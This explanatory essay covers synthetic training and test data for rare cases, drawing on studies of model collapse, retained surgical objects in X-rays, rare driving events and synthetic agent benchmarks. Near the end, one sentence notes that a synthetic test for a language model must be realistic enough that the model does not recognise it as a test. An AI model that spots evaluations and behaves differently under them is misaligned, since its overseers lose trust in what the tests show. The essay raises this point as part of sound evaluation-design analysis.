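Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned successive generations of a small language model, each on text generated by the one before. Performance declined over the generations, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data each time.

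Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers rarely throw away their real data. They trained sequences of small language models, starting with children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Test error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the originals. A simple linear model explains the difference. If the data is replaced, every generation adds the same error, so the error after n generations is n times the first. If the data accumulates, the i-th generation adds only 1/i² as much, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first.

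That is better evidence against models becoming useless than against their losing rare cases. In the same study, a face generator trained on accumulated data still produced both men and women, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in the research. They forecast that average error will not grow without limit under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare data, though nobody knows how much or how fast.

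Filtering can make the loss worse. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) analysed institutions that keep only the synthetic examples closest to their own limited data. They proved that, for data that follows a bell curve, variety shrinks towards zero over repeated rounds, even if the original data stays in the pool. The same mathematics applies when people choose the examples nearest to their ideal. A radiologist who kept only tumours resembling the 40 on file would remove the variants that the hospital lacks. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss by having several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging raw data.

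A hospital that buys scans once doesn't face repeated rounds, but even a single round can lose many rare cases. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (2026) compared generators of patient records with real hospital data and found that none reproduced the full range of rare diagnosis codes. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), even newer designs such as diffusion models aren't guaranteed to cover minority types, so developers have to measure coverage.

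### Ten images per class

In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) gave three types of generator only ten real images per class. They then trained classifiers on the synthetic images alone and tested the classifiers on real images.

On abdominal CT scans with 11 classes, classifiers trained on images from the better generators were about 60% accurate. On retinal scans with four classes, every classifier was close to random guessing. Yet the best generator's FID on the retinal scans was about 50, similar to the better generators' scores on the abdominal scans. FID scores from different datasets are only roughly comparable, but a developer who relied on them would have expected similar results.

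The images were only 28 pixels wide, and the generators were trained from scratch. A generator pretrained on related images has more information to use, as a study of a rare surgical error shows.

### Objects left behind after surgery

Surgeons occasionally leave a sponge or a needle fragment inside a patient. An X-ray before the end of the operation can reveal it, but the object may be faint or hidden among tubes and instruments. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SurgRFO*, report that even a large hospital may accumulate only a few hundred cases over decades. They gathered 144 from 18 years of X-rays, along with 944 X-rays without such objects, and built synthetic cases in two stages:

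1. They fine-tuned RoentGen, the chest X-ray generator from Wong's study, on surgical X-rays without left-behind objects, so that it could produce new backgrounds.
2. They trained a small diffusion model on crops of real left-behind objects. A program then placed each new object at a position and size typical of the real cases and blended it into a background.

The blending step looks for pixel values whose changes from point to point match a mixture of the object and the background:

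target change = β · (change in object) + (1 − β) · (change in background)

A higher β makes the object stand out more, and a lower one lets more of the background show through.

Two radiologists then tried to tell synthetic X-rays from real ones and recognised 70% and 75% of the synthetic images. Their ratings of image quality did not differ significantly between real and synthetic images.

The team trained three object detectors on the real images, with and without synthetic positives, and tested them on real X-rays.

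| Detector | Cases missed, real data only | With 500 synthetic | With 1,000 | With 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 79% | 67% | 61% | 33% |
| RetinaNet | 73% | 64% | 55% | 36% |
| YOLOv8l | 100% | 70% | 61% | 64% |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/33, so the test apparently contained 33 positive cases, which is enough to detect an effect this large. Faster R-CNN went from finding 7 of them to finding 22, and the Wilson intervals (11% to 38% and 50% to 80%) do not overlap. Even if the 22 included none of the original seven, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Based on the reported rates, the improved detector also wrongly flagged only about three of 272 clear X-rays.

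(The accuracy figures make the gain look larger than it was. Hu and colleagues give Faster R-CNN an accuracy of 67.2% before the synthetic images, but its other results imply about 91.5%.)

Results from a second hospital are much less certain. The team collected 20 positive cases there, but the reported changes are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests the test used only 12. RetinaNet's miss rate fell by 75 percentage points, or nine of 12 cases. The other two detectors each caught three more cases, which could easily be luck.

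This result supports judging synthetic data by downstream performance. Radiologists could usually recognise the images as synthetic, yet training on them greatly improved detection of real objects. However, the study did not compare them with simpler alternatives, such as showing the real positives more often or pasting real sponges onto other X-rays. YOLOv8l, which at first found none of 33 objects, may simply have needed a better training recipe.

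*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to want that comparison. It argues that adding synthetic examples of a rare class has the same effect as giving the real ones more weight, plus an error that nobody can control. The error vanishes only where the synthetic examples were unnecessary. If rare and common cases overlap, some synthetic rare cases will look more like common ones, and a larger sample does not fix this. Part of the argument may not apply to RoentGen, because it brings in knowledge from many other X-rays, but only a test against reweighting would show how much that knowledge adds.

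### Rare animals and unusual trucks

Researchers tried supplementing rare classes with synthetic data well before current generators existed. In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (2020), Beery, Liu and colleagues studied animal recognition in photographs from wildlife cameras, which capture some species very rarely. Adding deer rendered with game engines to the training data considerably reduced errors on real deer. More simulated images helped, and varied ones helped most, as with domain randomisation.

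*M4World* (2026) reports a much larger effect using a driving-video generator that can place chosen objects in a scene. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found only 1.0% of trucks carrying trees. Adding 500 synthetic clips of such trucks raised this to 69.7%, while the score on ordinary traffic barely changed (66.7% to 66.8%).

That difference is large enough to see without a careful sample-size calculation, provided the test covers more than a few trucks. Its value as evidence about safety depends on whether the test trucks were filmed on real roads, because a detector that learned the generator's version of a tree-hauling truck could find that version again without recognising a real one. The method also fixes only known gaps, since somebody had to notice that the detector failed on these trucks before anyone could generate them.

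Realistic dangerous scenes are harder to generate. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that generators designed to produce dangerous scenes can create ones that break the laws of physics or include drivers who behave unrealistically. Improving performance on such scenes may not reduce risk on the road.

### What experts know about cases they rarely see

Hu's 144 cases over 18 years average eight a year. If 20 radiologists shared them equally, each would see one every two and a half years. A reviewer of synthetic cases would therefore have to rely mostly on general knowledge of anatomy, X-rays and surgical equipment rather than on memories of similar cases.

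That knowledge is enough to reject a synthetic image in which an object passes through a bone or a sponge has an impossible shape. It helps much less in judging coverage, because a reviewer who has seen four left-behind sponges cannot say which kinds are missing from 2,000 synthetic ones. Radiologists also mostly remember the objects that somebody found, while a detector is most valuable for the ones that people overlook. According to Hu and colleagues, earlier research suggests that X-rays during surgery fail to reveal a substantial share of left-behind objects.

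A plausible example may also be useless for training. A detector that already finds bright, complete sponges in the middle of a clear lung learns little from another one. The useful examples are those the detector gets wrong, and a developer can find them only by running it. Experts can then check whether those examples are correct. This fits the view that validation should combine downstream performance with expert judgment, and it saves radiologists time because they review only images that might change the detector. Focusing on the detector's errors may not work for every task, since typical examples seem to have helped with high-risk skin conditions in the study by Ktena and colleagues.

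Even a correct verdict on every synthetic example would not tell the hospital how often the detector will miss a real sponge.

### Getting more evidence about real cases

Pooling test cases is the most direct remedy. At eight cases a year, one hospital system would need about 19 years to collect the 155 positives in the earlier calculation, while ten such systems would need about two. Without sharing any images, each hospital can run both detectors on its own cases and report how many were found by both, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. The results should be reported for each hospital as well as combined, because a gain at a large hospital could hide a loss at a small one.

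Targeted collection looks for rare cases directly. If a case occurs 0.1% of the time, finding 300 examples by random search would take about 300,000 cases. For driving, *nuReasoning* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, to search recorded drives. The model scores clips from 1 to 10, looking for unusual events that make the car brake, swerve, wait or change its route. This is far cheaper than staging accidents, which *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) notes is dangerous and difficult to set up. However, the search can only find events that the model recognises. Hu's cases have a similar limit. The team found them through radiology reports and surgical notes, so the test could not include objects that nobody ever discovered.

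Stress tests create the dangerous situation in simulation. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) starts from real traffic scenes and turns them into crashes and near-crashes. Such a test can estimate how often a system fails in a given situation, but not how often the situation arises. The overall risk depends on both:

risk = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + … + fₖrₖ

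Here, f is how often each kind of situation occurs, and r is the failure rate within it. A system that fails 10% of the time in a situation that occurs once in 10,000 drives will fail that way once per 100,000 drives. Estimates of f have to come from real driving records, and the sum leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate.

Stress tests also need enough scenes. *OpenLongTail* (2026) trains driving models on synthetic rare events and tests them in a simulator. Two of the models had a collision rate of 12.5% at complex intersections and zero in scenes with cyclists, uncommon vehicles or roadworks. One crash in eight scenes would give 12.5%. If each zero also came from eight scenes, the true collision rate for that type of scene could still be as high as 31%.

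Monitoring a detector in use covers situations that no earlier test included. If a detector fails once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 uses give a 95% chance of at least one failure. But someone has to notice the failure to learn from it, and an X-ray with a missed surgical sponge passes as clear until the patient returns with symptoms. A hospital therefore has to follow up patients whose X-rays the detector cleared, and it should not rely on monitoring to find problems that a pooled test could have found before anyone was hurt.

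### Why synthetic test sets need their own validation

When real test cases are scarce, developers may want to generate synthetic ones, but the results would measure performance only on synthetic cases. A hospital could quickly test a model on 300 synthetic tumours, and the larger sample would narrow the confidence interval. However, the interval would not include the error from any difference between those tumours and real ones.

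Mistakes in a test set directly distort the score. If 18% of the "tumour" scans contain no tumour, a perfect classifier would leave them unflagged and appear to have a sensitivity of 82%. A worse classifier that had learned to flag the generator's texture could score 100%. A classifier is especially likely to learn that texture if the same generator produced its training data, so the test scans should at least come from an unrelated generator.

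*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem for AI agents that use software tools. The paper's software checks whether the stored answers fulfil the requests, how closely the synthetic tasks resemble real ones, and how varied they are. One trial started with requests for tourist attractions in which sport and several other types were rare. Replacing words such as "art" with "sporting" raised the variety score from 0.48 to 0.65, but validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82 because the request now asked about sport while the next reply might still offer museums or concerts. When GPT-4o-mini wrote complete new conversations instead, the variety score was 0.70 and validity was 0.99.

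A synthetic test may rank systems correctly but give the wrong failure rates. When Wang, Maddi and colleagues masked more of the words in real requests and had a language model fill them in, the patterns of tool use the tasks required changed more, but the ranking of three agents largely held. This is modest evidence, because three agents can finish in only six orders. Even a correct ranking is not enough for a safety decision, because the better of two detectors may still miss too many sponges.

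Before trusting a synthetic test set, the hospital can take these steps:

1. Have radiologists check every test label, which is realistic for 300 scans but not for 10,000.
2. Generate test scans of a commoner tumour in the same way, and run several classifiers on both these and real scans of it.
3. Compare the actual sensitivities as well as the rankings.
4. Run the same classifiers on the few real scans of the rare tumour, to see whether the results are at least compatible.

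Poor agreement on the more common tumour would be a reason to stop, but good agreement would not prove that the rare one is simulated equally well. A synthetic test for a language model also has to be realistic enough that the model does not identify it as a likely test.

Synthetic tests are more reliable for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a hospital's classifier misses even one synthetic tumour, and a radiologist confirms that the scan is plausible and correctly labelled, the hospital has found a weakness worth investigating. If the classifier detects all 300 tumours in a synthetic test set, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on its miss rate. That limit applies only to tumours from the same generator, and real tumours may be harder to detect.
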